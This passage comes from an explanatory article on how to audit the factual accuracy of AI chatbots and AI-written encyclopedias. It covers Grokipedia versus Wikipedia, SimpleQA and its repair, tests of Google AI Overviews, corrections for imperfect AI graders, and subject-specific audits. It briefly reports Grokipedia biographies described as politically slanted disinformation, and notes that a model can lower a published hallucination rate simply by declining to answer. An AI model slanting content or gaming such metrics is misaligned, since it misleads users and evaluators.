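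This division matters for an accuracy audit because the errors may be concentrated in the new text. In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) found that articles were often almost entirely lifted from Wikipedia, and that where they differed, Grokipedia's information was error-prone and poorly sourced. Ten claims drawn from a mostly copied article will largely test the work of Wikipedia's editors. To test what Grok contributes, an auditor should first compare the two texts, then draw claims only from passages that Grokipedia added or changed.

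### Judging Wikipedia's rival by Wikipedia

Checking claims against Wikipedia favors any encyclopedia that copies it. *Art museums on Wikidata; comparing three comparisons of Grokipedia and Wikipedia* (Makowska and Bayer, 2026) reports that a Cornell team found the same grammatical error, "Commissioned on 1996", in the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on the Mejia Thermal Power Station. If the year had also been wrong, a check against Wikipedia would still have marked Grokipedia's copy as supported.

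Checking claims against Wikipedia penalizes an encyclopedia for correcting Wikipedia's errors. In 2005, Wikipedia's article on Mendeleev said that he was the 14th child in his family, when he was the 13th. A check against that version would have marked the correct number as refuted. Musk promised that Grokipedia would be more accurate than Wikipedia, but this kind of check could never confirm that, even if it were true.

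Saeed and Razniewski's second source of evidence, a web search that excluded Wikipedia and its copies, reduces the problem. With this evidence, GPT-5-mini's lead over Grokipedia fell by more than half, so some of the original lead may reflect similarity to Wikipedia rather than accuracy. The rest of the web isn't fully independent of Wikipedia either, because people who write for other sites consult it. Nature avoided this circularity by asking experts, who could find errors in both encyclopedias.

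The Cornell team's study, *What did Elon change?* (2025), ran into the same difficulty when it rated each encyclopedia's sources. Makowska and Bayer report that the team first used Wikipedia's list of reliable and unreliable publications. By that standard, 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's went to generally reliable sources. Because Wikipedia does well by its own rules, the team repeated the analysis with quality ratings from an academic study, and Wikipedia's sources again rated higher. Neither set of ratings covered most of the citations, but their agreement makes it less likely that Wikipedia's rules alone produced the difference.

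### When people check their own entries

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a blind expert comparison of Grokipedia and Wikipedia on the scale of Nature's. The nearest substitutes come from journalists who checked articles about themselves. They knew the facts better than any outside expert, but they also knew which encyclopedia they were reading and had a personal interest in how it described them.

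Adair, who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him. He classified only seven as hallucinations, details that Grok seemed to have made up. He found none in Wikipedia's 700-word article. The difference in length does not explain this result. At Grokipedia's rate, a 700-word article would contain four errors on average, and if errors occur independently, it would have none only about 2% of the time. Still, the comparison covers articles about only one person.

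In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026), a reporter for The New York Times, found the basic details of his Grokipedia biography accurate but called the article "full of disinformation", which he blamed on a requirement that Grok present a conservative viewpoint. A grader that happened to choose ten claims about his education and career could have given the article a perfect score.

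Grokipedia had a second article about Adair, which mixed his life with that of another Bill Adair, a baseball player and coach who died in 2002. Saeed and Razniewski found similar cases, including one article that blended three men named Martin Schmidt. Such an article can pass a claim-by-claim check even though the person it describes doesn't exist. A search for "Bill Adair" may return pages about both men, which would support both the claim that he managed the Chicago White Sox and the claim that he founded PolitiFact. To catch this, the grader has to check that all the supporting pages are about the same person, which it cannot do if it treats every claim separately.

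### Omission and balance

A claim-level check examines only the claims in a text, so it cannot detect omissions. Adair considered Wikipedia's article about him free of errors, but he thought it dwelt on trivial events, gave too little weight to more important ones and contained no criticism of his work. An audit of its claims could still give it a score of 100%. Omitting uncertain statements can even raise a source's score, because it leaves fewer claims that could fail the check.

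Experts can partly make up for this by listing the essential points beforehand. Taking the list from Wikipedia would be easier but would bring back the circularity, because the rival would lose points for every fact that only Wikipedia's editors thought worth including.

Balance is even harder to check, because a slanted article can consist entirely of true statements. In one experiment, Saeed and Razniewski had models write about each topic three times, as a neutral, a left-leaning and a conservative author. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used more words such as "exploitation" and "plunder", while the conservative ones used more of the language of trade and development. Yet for any one model and topic, precision differed by at most 3.6 points between the three versions, so a slant that readers would notice would hardly change the accuracy score.

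Researchers who study balance therefore measure things like which kinds of sources an article cites, rather than whether its claims are true. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) classified the sources cited by Grokipedia and Wikipedia and found that Grokipedia cites proportionally fewer academic and news sources. A check on 200 core topics in September 2026 found the same. These results show whose work each encyclopedia relies on, but not whether its articles are fair.

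*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) uses biographies of 1,614 American politicians to estimate how conservative each article's author seems to be. Grokipedia's version seems to have a more conservative author than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. The most liberal politicians' biographies are further left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and the most conservative politicians' biographies are further right. Because Wikipedia is again the point of comparison, the result cannot show which encyclopedia is closer to neutral. If Wikipedia leans left, the shift for Republicans could be a correction, but such a correction would not also move the most liberal politicians' biographies further left.

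## Answer keys, graders and cited sources

An audit can be no more accurate than its answer key. If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, a chatbot that is always right will score 97%, and one that repeats the key's mistakes will gain points for them. Errors in the key matter more as chatbots improve. They make little difference to a chatbot that scores 40%, but they could account for a third of the apparent errors of one that scores 91%. The grader may add further mistakes, as Nature's unchecked reviewers may have done.

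### How OpenAI wrote the SimpleQA questions

Many tests of factual knowledge use SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI made it. Question writers had to choose facts with a single, unchanging answer and link to a page that supported it. They also checked four answers from OpenAI's models and kept a question only if at least one was wrong. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed or if all the supporting pages came from one website.

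As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, chosen at random. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that the grader was wrong in 15 cases and the third person in 13. The other 28 came from faults in the questions or the key. Some questions were ambiguous, for example because they didn't specify driving or flying distance. Others had two right answers, such as a question about the year an exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, which was there in both 2014 and 2015. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

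The true share may be higher, because this check could reveal a fault only when the third person disagreed with the key. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, so all three people may sometimes have copied the same mistake from it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later test, includes a set of questions based on what many users want to know, and Wikipedia must support every answer. That requirement suits a test of what models could have learned in training, but any error in the supporting Wikipedia page becomes part of the key.

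SimpleQA's grader, a ChatGPT model, marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An auditor can give one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and −*p* for a wrong answer. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, 36.1% wrong and abstained on the rest. GPT-4o scores higher if there is no penalty for wrong answers, but Claude overtakes it once *p* exceeds about 0.38.

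### How Google's researchers repaired the key

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced the set to 1,000 questions.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
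| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 |

Most of these cuts had nothing to do with wrong answers. For example, 119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. Of the 1,218 questions that reached the check for ambiguity and conflicting sources, 145 (12%) failed it. That is four times OpenAI's estimate, but the 1,218 were not a random sample. In the earlier steps, the researchers had favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Good models will usually be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so this selection probably raised the share of faulty questions.

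The researchers also relaxed the grading of numbers, which originally had to match the key to the last significant figure. The key gives 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, so 8,333 counted as wrong. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The check for conflicting sources and the new ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, although the model had not changed. Removing the easiest questions then lowered the score to 55.6.

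To find unclear grading rules, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark the same answers ten times and read the ones whose marks varied most. They then instructed it to ignore extra information and to count an answer as not attempted if it listed several candidates without choosing one. This method takes little effort, but it can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time.

Google's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first on both the original test and the repaired one, with almost the same score on each, so the repairs didn't create its lead. But selecting questions that particular models had failed may have put those models and closely related ones at a disadvantage. GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored significantly lower on the repaired version than on the original.

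### The test of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above its search results. In April 2026, The New York Times published a test of them it had commissioned from Oumi, an AI start-up. A program typed the SimpleQA questions into Google through an ordinary browser and saved each overview with the pages it linked to. GPT-5 compared each overview with the SimpleQA answer key. HallOumi++, a model built by Oumi, judged whether the linked text supported each sentence of the overview.

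The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives results for two rounds, one before and one after Google changed the underlying model. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Share of correct answers not fully supported by the linked pages | 37% | 56% |
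| Correct and fully supported | about 54% | about 40% |

Some of the errors occurred even though Google had found the right page. One overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions another overview that gave baseball player Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date of his death wrong. The 91% covers only the answer to the question asked, so a "correct" overview can still contain a false statement.

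Google objected to the key, to the questions and to the use of one AI model to grade another. The objection to the key has some merit. If 3% of the key is wrong and the overviews were right on all of those questions, their accuracy in February was 94%, not 91%. The true effect is probably smaller, because an overview may draw on the same mistaken page as the key. A faulty key can't easily explain the rise from 85% to 91%, since Oumi used the same one both times.

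Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and SimpleQAVerified are within about three points of each other. This reply is weak because Haas and colleagues deliberately made the repaired test harder again after cleaning it. The repaired questions all come from the original set, so Oumi could have used the corrected key to regrade the overviews it had already collected for those questions.

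The second objection is that SimpleQA doesn't resemble real searches. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) quotes Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who called this objection "somewhat valid". People rarely type such complete questions into Google. But it isn't clear whether the mismatch makes the overviews look better or worse. OpenAI chose questions that its models got wrong from memory, and a search can make such questions easy. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use search tools, so by that standard 91% is not impressive for a search engine.

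Oumi's selection of overviews raises another doubt. It analysed only those whose links all led to specific passages its program could find, and it doesn't state how many were left. These overviews may have been better or worse than the rest.

Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells tools for building models like HallOumi, and it offers new users free credits in its account of the study. This is more of a concern for the figures on support than for those on correctness, because anyone can repeat the comparison with the answer key using another grader, but Oumi had not released HallOumi++ to the public. Google has an interest too, and the computer scientist David Bader pointed out to Ortiz that it had published no independently verified accuracy figures of its own.

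### Multiplying the error rate by all searches

Several news outlets used the 9% error rate to estimate the total number of wrong answers. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, and TechSpot calculated that users could see more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gave a total of up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. TechSpot's estimate is more than twice Chandler's, although both are based on the same audit.

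The calculation needs three numbers:

wrong overviews = searches × share of searches with an overview × share of those overviews that are wrong

Only the first is known. The best evidence on the second is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for searches that began with a question word and 9.5% for all others. SimpleQA consists of questions, the kind of search that most often produces an overview.

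With 13.7% as the second number and 9% as the third, the total falls to about 7 million an hour. This estimate is also unreliable, because half of the trending searches were about sport and the 9% still comes from SimpleQA. Google almost certainly shows a great many wrong answers, but nobody outside the company can say how many without a random sample of the overviews that real users see.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

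Google's third objection, that one AI model graded another, is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *A* be the true accuracy, *s* the share of right answers that the grader accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The grader's observed score is then

observed = *sA* + *f*(1 − *A*)

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = (observed − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimates based on imperfect screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula.

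Suppose the observed score is 91%, *s* is 98% and *f* is 10%. Then *A* = (0.91 − 0.10)/(0.98 − 0.10) = 92.0%. The value for *s* is realistic for short answers. In OpenAI's check with the third person, the grader accepted 944 answers and wrongly rejected 15, which makes *s* about 98.4% if all accepted answers were right. The table shows how corrected accuracy changes with *f* when *s* is 98%.

| Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | Observed score 91% | Observed score 40% |
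|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9% | 40.8% |
| 10% | 92.0% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 91.0% | 25.6% |
| 30% | 89.7% | 14.7% |

A lenient grader can hide most of a poor source's errors, but it does little harm when the source is good, because there are few wrong answers to accept. For a good source, *s*, the share of right answers the grader accepts, matters much more. If *s* is 95% and *f*, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 10%, an observed accuracy of 91% is corrected to 95.3%.

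People have to estimate *s* and *f* by checking some of the grader's decisions, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the 91% comes from 4,000 answers, and people check the grader on 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the margin of error grows from 0.9 points to about 3.1, mostly because 100 right answers give only a rough estimate of *s*. With 400 right answers, the margin would be about 1.8 points.

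Oumi also checked its graders by hand, but it describes the sample as small and gives few details. For HallOumi++, it mentions 25 accurate overviews, with no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Since 3% of 25 is less than one, these rates must refer to sentences, and Oumi doesn't say how many there were. It also gives no error rates for the model that graded correctness, which Oumi calls GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. Readers therefore can't apply the correction to the 91%.

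The values of *s* and *f* may also differ between the sources being compared. Suppose two chatbots both score 91% and *f* is 10% for both, but the grader accepts 98% of the first chatbot's right answers and only 94% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes long, roundabout answers. Their true accuracies are then 92.0% and 96.4%. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real case in which using one model's grading errors to correct both scores made the better model look clearly worse. The grader was much better at telling right from wrong in one model's biology answers than in the other's. An auditor comparing chatbots therefore needs a separate hand check for each.

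The correction doesn't account for errors in the answer key. If the people who check the grader use the same key, *A* is only the share of answers that agree with that key.

### Human and automatic graders

An automatic grader mainly saves human time. Xu and colleagues had a Grok model check 98,020 claims from AI Overviews against the pages they cited. At two minutes per claim, a person would have needed more than 3,200 hours. With a fixed number of hours, an auditor can either grade answers directly or check an automatic grader that marks many more. According to a formula in Lee and colleagues, if the source is right 90% of the time, checking the grader gives a more precise result only if the grader correctly judges at least about 93% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones.

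Automatic graders can reach that level on simple tasks. When OpenAI's researchers read 300 of the SimpleQA grader's decisions, they disagreed with two. In the study by Xu and colleagues, two people reviewed 100 of the program's verdicts, 20 for each of its five labels, and confirmed 98. They worked from the references the program had matched to each claim, so they could have missed support in a page it had overlooked. Twenty verdicts per label is also a small sample, since a program that was wrong on 14% of its verdicts for a label would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right.

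Human graders make mistakes too. In OpenAI's check, the third person gave an incomplete answer to seven questions and contradicted their own source on six. But people tend to make these mistakes on different questions, so a second person will often catch them. Adding a second language model helps less, because two models often make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide how two sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. The average correlation was 0.39. Treating the models' verdicts like repeated answers to one question gives a design effect of 1 + 8 × 0.39 ≈ 4.1, so the nine models were equivalent to only 9/4.1 ≈ 2.2 independent graders. Even when all nine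 agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, and the best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

People disagree on many of these sentence pairs, so graders should share fewer errors when matching a date to a key. But other studies have also found that graders share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated that their ten graders provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only because the calculation ignored shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Switching to a cheaper type of automatic grader may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two such graders made many of the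 same mistakes as language models.

The most serious problem for an accuracy audit is a grader that has learned the same falsehood as the chatbot it is grading. Without an answer key, the grader may accept the falsehood because its training data contained it too. A good key reduces this risk because the grader only has to compare two texts. A grader from a different developer is also safer. Oumi used one for correctness when it had an OpenAI model grade Google's overviews. In LLMpedia, by contrast, one OpenAI model graded another's articles, although it had web pages to compare them with.

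### Checking whether the cited pages support the answer

A reader who doubts a statement in an encyclopedia article can look for it in the book the article cites. A grounding test similarly checks a chatbot's statements against the pages it links to.

Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims in AI Overviews. The pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

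Oumi reported that 33% of claims were unsupported, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found for the same product at about the same time. The two studies used different questions, graders and evidence. Many links in an overview lead to a particular passage, and Oumi checked claims against those passages, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited pages. If the supporting sentence is two paragraphs below the linked passage, a claim may fail Oumi's test but pass Xu's. The full page is the fairer standard, because a reader who follows the link can read on.

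The 11.0% figure has its own weaknesses. The researchers left out YouTube, Facebook and other social media because they couldn't reliably collect the pages. YouTube was the most-cited site, and a claim supported only by a video would count as unsupported. The program that split the overviews into claims also missed about 17% of the facts in a sample, and nobody knows how well the cited pages supported those.

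The share of answers that are fully supported can be much lower than the share of claims that are supported. The overviews in this study contained 13 claims on average. If each claim had an 89% chance of being supported, independently of the others, only about 22% of 13-claim overviews would be fully supported. Length could therefore explain part of the rise from 37% to 56% in the share of correct answers without full support. If 5% of claims were unsupported in both rounds, an increase from 9 to 16 claims per overview would be enough to produce the whole rise. Oumi doesn't report how long the overviews were, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from poorer sourcing.

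A statement can also be false even when the cited page supports it. According to The Decoder, Google's overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, and cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of the cited websites separately and found that it was largely unrelated to whether the pages supported the claims. Better sources would fix errors that come from the cited pages, but not errors in summarizing them.

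An auditor can separate these faults by recording, for each answer, both whether it is correct and whether the cited pages support it. In Oumi's February round, about 40% of the overviews were correct and fully supported, 51% were correct without full support, and 9% were wrong. The most useful missing figure is how many of the wrong answers matched the cited pages. If most did, Google needs to choose better pages. Otherwise, its model is misreading the pages or adding to them.

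## How accuracy audits differ by subject

A chatbot that answers 80% of an auditor's questions correctly may get 95% of the geography questions right and only 50% of the tax questions. Somebody filling in a tax return can't see this from the overall score. Subjects also differ in how auditors can establish the correct answer. A pharmacist can look up the maximum dose of a drug, while a historian often has to weigh conflicting evidence, and a death toll in the news may change by the evening.

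### Drugs and history on Wikipedia

In a 2008 study, Kevin Clauson and colleagues looked up 80 questions about drugs in Wikipedia and in Medscape Drug Reference, a free database for health professionals. Wikipedia contained an answer to 40% of the questions and Medscape to 82.5%. The researchers found no factual errors in Wikipedia, while four of Medscape's answers conflicted with their answer key, so an auditor who checked only the statements in each source would have ranked Wikipedia first. But they counted 48 omissions in Wikipedia and 14 in Medscape, and Wikipedia answered none of the questions about doses.

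Kräenbring and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2014, when they checked the German Wikipedia for facts about 100 drugs taken from German pharmacology textbooks. Its information was 99.7% accurate but only 83.8% complete. Completeness ranged from 91.3% for what a drug treats to 68.0% for how the body absorbs and removes it. The researchers judged 62.5% of the missing information irrelevant to students, so Wikipedia lacked only about 6% of what a student needed. A patient or a prescribing doctor would need different facts, so the same articles would get a different score for them.

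In history, the quality of an article depends on more than factual accuracy. For his 2006 article *Can History Be Open Source?*, the historian Roy Rosenzweig read 25 Wikipedia biographies closely and found clear factual errors in only four. He also compared Wikipedia's article on Abraham Lincoln with one by the Civil War historian James McPherson in *American National Biography Online*. Neither contained factual errors, so counting errors would not have distinguished them, but Rosenzweig thought McPherson's was much better, partly because it put Lincoln's life in a richer context.

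Lucy Holman Rector judged Wikipedia more harshly in 2008, when she compared nine of its historical articles with those in Britannica and two specialised reference works. She found inaccuracies in eight of the nine Wikipedia articles, and put Wikipedia's accuracy at 80%, against 95–96% for the other works. She also found at least five passages that Wikipedia had copied without naming the source. If they were correct, these passages would have counted in Wikipedia's favour in a check of facts alone.

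The difference between errors in four of 25 articles and errors in eight of nine is too large to be explained by chance. Rector and Rosenzweig chose different articles, and they may also have differed in how closely they checked or what they counted as an error. Two error rates can therefore measure different things even when they cover the same subject in the same encyclopedia.

### Medicine

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), two experts rated the 250 answers and found 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% (49 answers) highly problematic.

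According to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), the researchers chose topics on which misinformation is common and designed the prompts to strain the models. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but these figures don't estimate how often patients get bad advice. News coverage can easily miss this, as in CIDRAP's headline *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, which presents the result as a general rate.

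The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2, all of which were available by December 2024.

*Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* scored 100 answers by five chatbots on a scale of 0 to 3 for agreement with clinical guidelines. It found no harmful advice and no direct contradiction of the guidelines, but average scores ranged from 2.63 for ChatGPT to 1.49 for Gemini, and Gemini and Kimi left out more key information than the others. *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information*, a review of studies, also found that overtly dangerous recommendations were uncommon, though several studies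 cautioned that missing warnings could cause harm.

Tiller's experts and the bladder cancer researchers may both be right, since an answer can be problematic without being dangerous. Draelos and colleagues rated answers to patients seeking medical advice on both measures. According to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, they found 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic and 5% unsafe, compared with 43.2% and 13% of Llama's. A newspaper could have reported either the problematic or the unsafe percentages as the rate of bad medical answers.

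Some medical audits rate the quality of health information without measuring its accuracy. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used standard instruments for this in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, and warn that a higher score does not establish greater factual accuracy. One instrument, DISCERN, was a poor fit because it concerns treatment and most of the questions were not about treatment. A dated clinical guideline, together with a list of the warnings a patient must receive, is a better standard for checking accuracy.

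### Personal finance

In September 2026, Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers, published a test of 18 models. The company asked each model 121 questions, five times each, on topics such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time.

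Most of these failures were omissions. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. A missing figure, limit or deadline accounted for 18.4% of the failures, and other kinds of incompleteness for 37.1%. If Saturn put each failed answer in only one category, about 32% of all answers failed because they were incomplete and about 25% for other reasons. Invented rules caused 6.1% of the failures, or about 3.5% of all answers.

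The strict standard is defensible. A chatbot may correctly tell a British saver of 56 that he can take money out of his pension, but he could lose thousands of pounds if it doesn't mention the tax. But "57% wrong" misdescribes the result, and the score depends heavily on how many points Saturn required. If a chatbot has a chance *r* of getting each point right, independently of the others, and a full answer needs *k* points, the chance of passing is

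pass rate = *r*ᵏ

With *r* at 90%, a chatbot passes 53% of the time when *k* is 6, 43% when it is 8 and 12% when it is 20. Saturn's actual pass rates were 54% on easy questions, 43% overall and 12% on hard ones, which combined several tax rules. Longer lists of required points could therefore explain the whole drop, even if the models were just as reliable on each point. Publishing the share of required points that each model got right would show whether they do.

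The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%. This comparison is more dependable because both groups faced the same questions and rules. Saturn has an interest in the headline figure because it sells to more than 750 advice firms, whose services compete with free chatbots.

Which?, a British consumer organisation, used search trends to choose 15 common questions on the same subject and put them to the free versions of five AI tools. These questions should be closer to what most people ask than Saturn's multi-part tax problems, which are more like what people might pay an adviser to solve. Neither set would give a general error rate for financial questions.

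### Public services

The government's own rules are the obvious standard for checking an answer about how to renew a passport. For CitizenQuery-UK, Majithia and colleagues relied entirely on gov.uk, the British government's website, and had a language model write an expected answer to each question from the relevant page. This works for rules that the national government sets, but gov.uk may not have the full answer on matters that Scotland or a local council decides. These expected answers also go out of date whenever the government changes a rule, as the researchers acknowledge.

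Their scoring rewards answers that are both supported and complete. Suppose that the expected answer contains *K* facts and the chatbot's answer makes *M* claims, *S* of which the expected answer supports. Then

precision *P* = *S*/*M*

recall *R* = *S*/*K*, with a maximum of 1

score = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

A low value for either *P* or *R* lowers the score. Precision here counts every unsupported claim against the chatbot, whereas LLMpedia's precision excludes unverifiable claims. Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models without example answers, and their average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

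These scores look too high for the formula. Claude's answers made about 17 more claims than the expected answers, which were only about 500 characters long. Suppose an expected answer has ten facts and Claude's answer makes 27 claims. If each fact supports one claim, precision is 10/27 and the score is 0.54. To reach 0.87, the ten facts would have to support about 21 claims. The researchers found that claims in the same answer rarely overlapped, so it is more likely that the grader, a small Llama model, accepted many claims that the expected answer didn't contain. The researchers report that it agreed well with human graders, but they give no error rate.

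The average also doesn't show how the scores are spread. ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median score than Claude (0.96 compared with 0.92) but a lower average (0.81), because it gave more very poor answers. The Open Data Institute, the London research organisation that produced the benchmark, concluded that such inconsistency makes the models hard to rely on.

The study also recommended that models admit ignorance more often. None of the 11 models abstained on more than 1.4% of the questions, and the true rates may be even lower for most of them, because the program that detected abstentions wrongly flagged about 0.7% of ordinary answers. The researchers also used an unusual definition of abstention, which included responses that pointed out a mistaken assumption in the question without answering further. In an audit of breaking news, that may be the response the auditor wants.

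### Breaking news

A chatbot has to search the web to answer questions about this morning's news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on such questions, with web search switched on, over 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from the latest articles of each of six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish.

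Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 at 95.0%, GPT-5 at 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini at 69.0%. Gemini's lead over Grok 4 is too small to mean much, because the questions were in Gemini's own style and may have been easier for it.

The five answer options raised these scores. When the researchers repeated the test without options on one day in April, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points for the best systems and by about 16 on average. Another sign is that models scored 51% to 61% with web search switched off, although random guessing would give 20%. They may have ruled out implausible options, and some questions asked about older facts that the news had only mentioned, such as when a Turkish district separated from its neighbour.

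Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues explain that the English sources reported different details from the Hindi articles. Some of the errors may therefore be disagreements between sources, since the researchers marked answers against the BBC's article. One way to make such an answer key more reliable is to ask what a named person said. In a question about prisoners transferred from Syria to Iraq, for example, the researchers asked for the number a particular spokesman had given, so the answer stays correct even if a later count differs.

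The researchers also changed a detail in some questions so that they assumed something false. The models' accuracy fell from 88–96% on normal questions to 19–70% on these. The model that detected the false detail most often, 80% of the time, ranked second in accuracy. The most accurate model detected it 59% of the time but was better at finding the correct fact. An auditor who recorded only whether a model detected the false detail would have ranked these two in the wrong order for accuracy.

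### Scoring abstention across subjects

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test that scores answers in several subjects the same way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science with engineering and mathematics. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. The models answer from memory and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

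The grading rules are stricter for some kinds of fact than for others. If the key gives a company's earnings as 100 million, an answer of 100.2 million is correct. But a software version number or the section number of a law has to match exactly, so "1.5" is wrong if the key is "1.5.0".

If a model gives *c* correct, *p* partly correct and *i* incorrect answers and abstains *a* times, its score is

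index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is right. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did *not* get right. The rate is easy to misread, since a model that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and the other ten wrongly has a rate of 100%. A model can also lower its rate by declining to answer. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

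In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* standings with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, although Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model listed. The following numbers per 100 questions are derived from the published scores and rounded.

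| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Partly correct or unanswered | 37 | 10 |
| Index | 54 | 46 |

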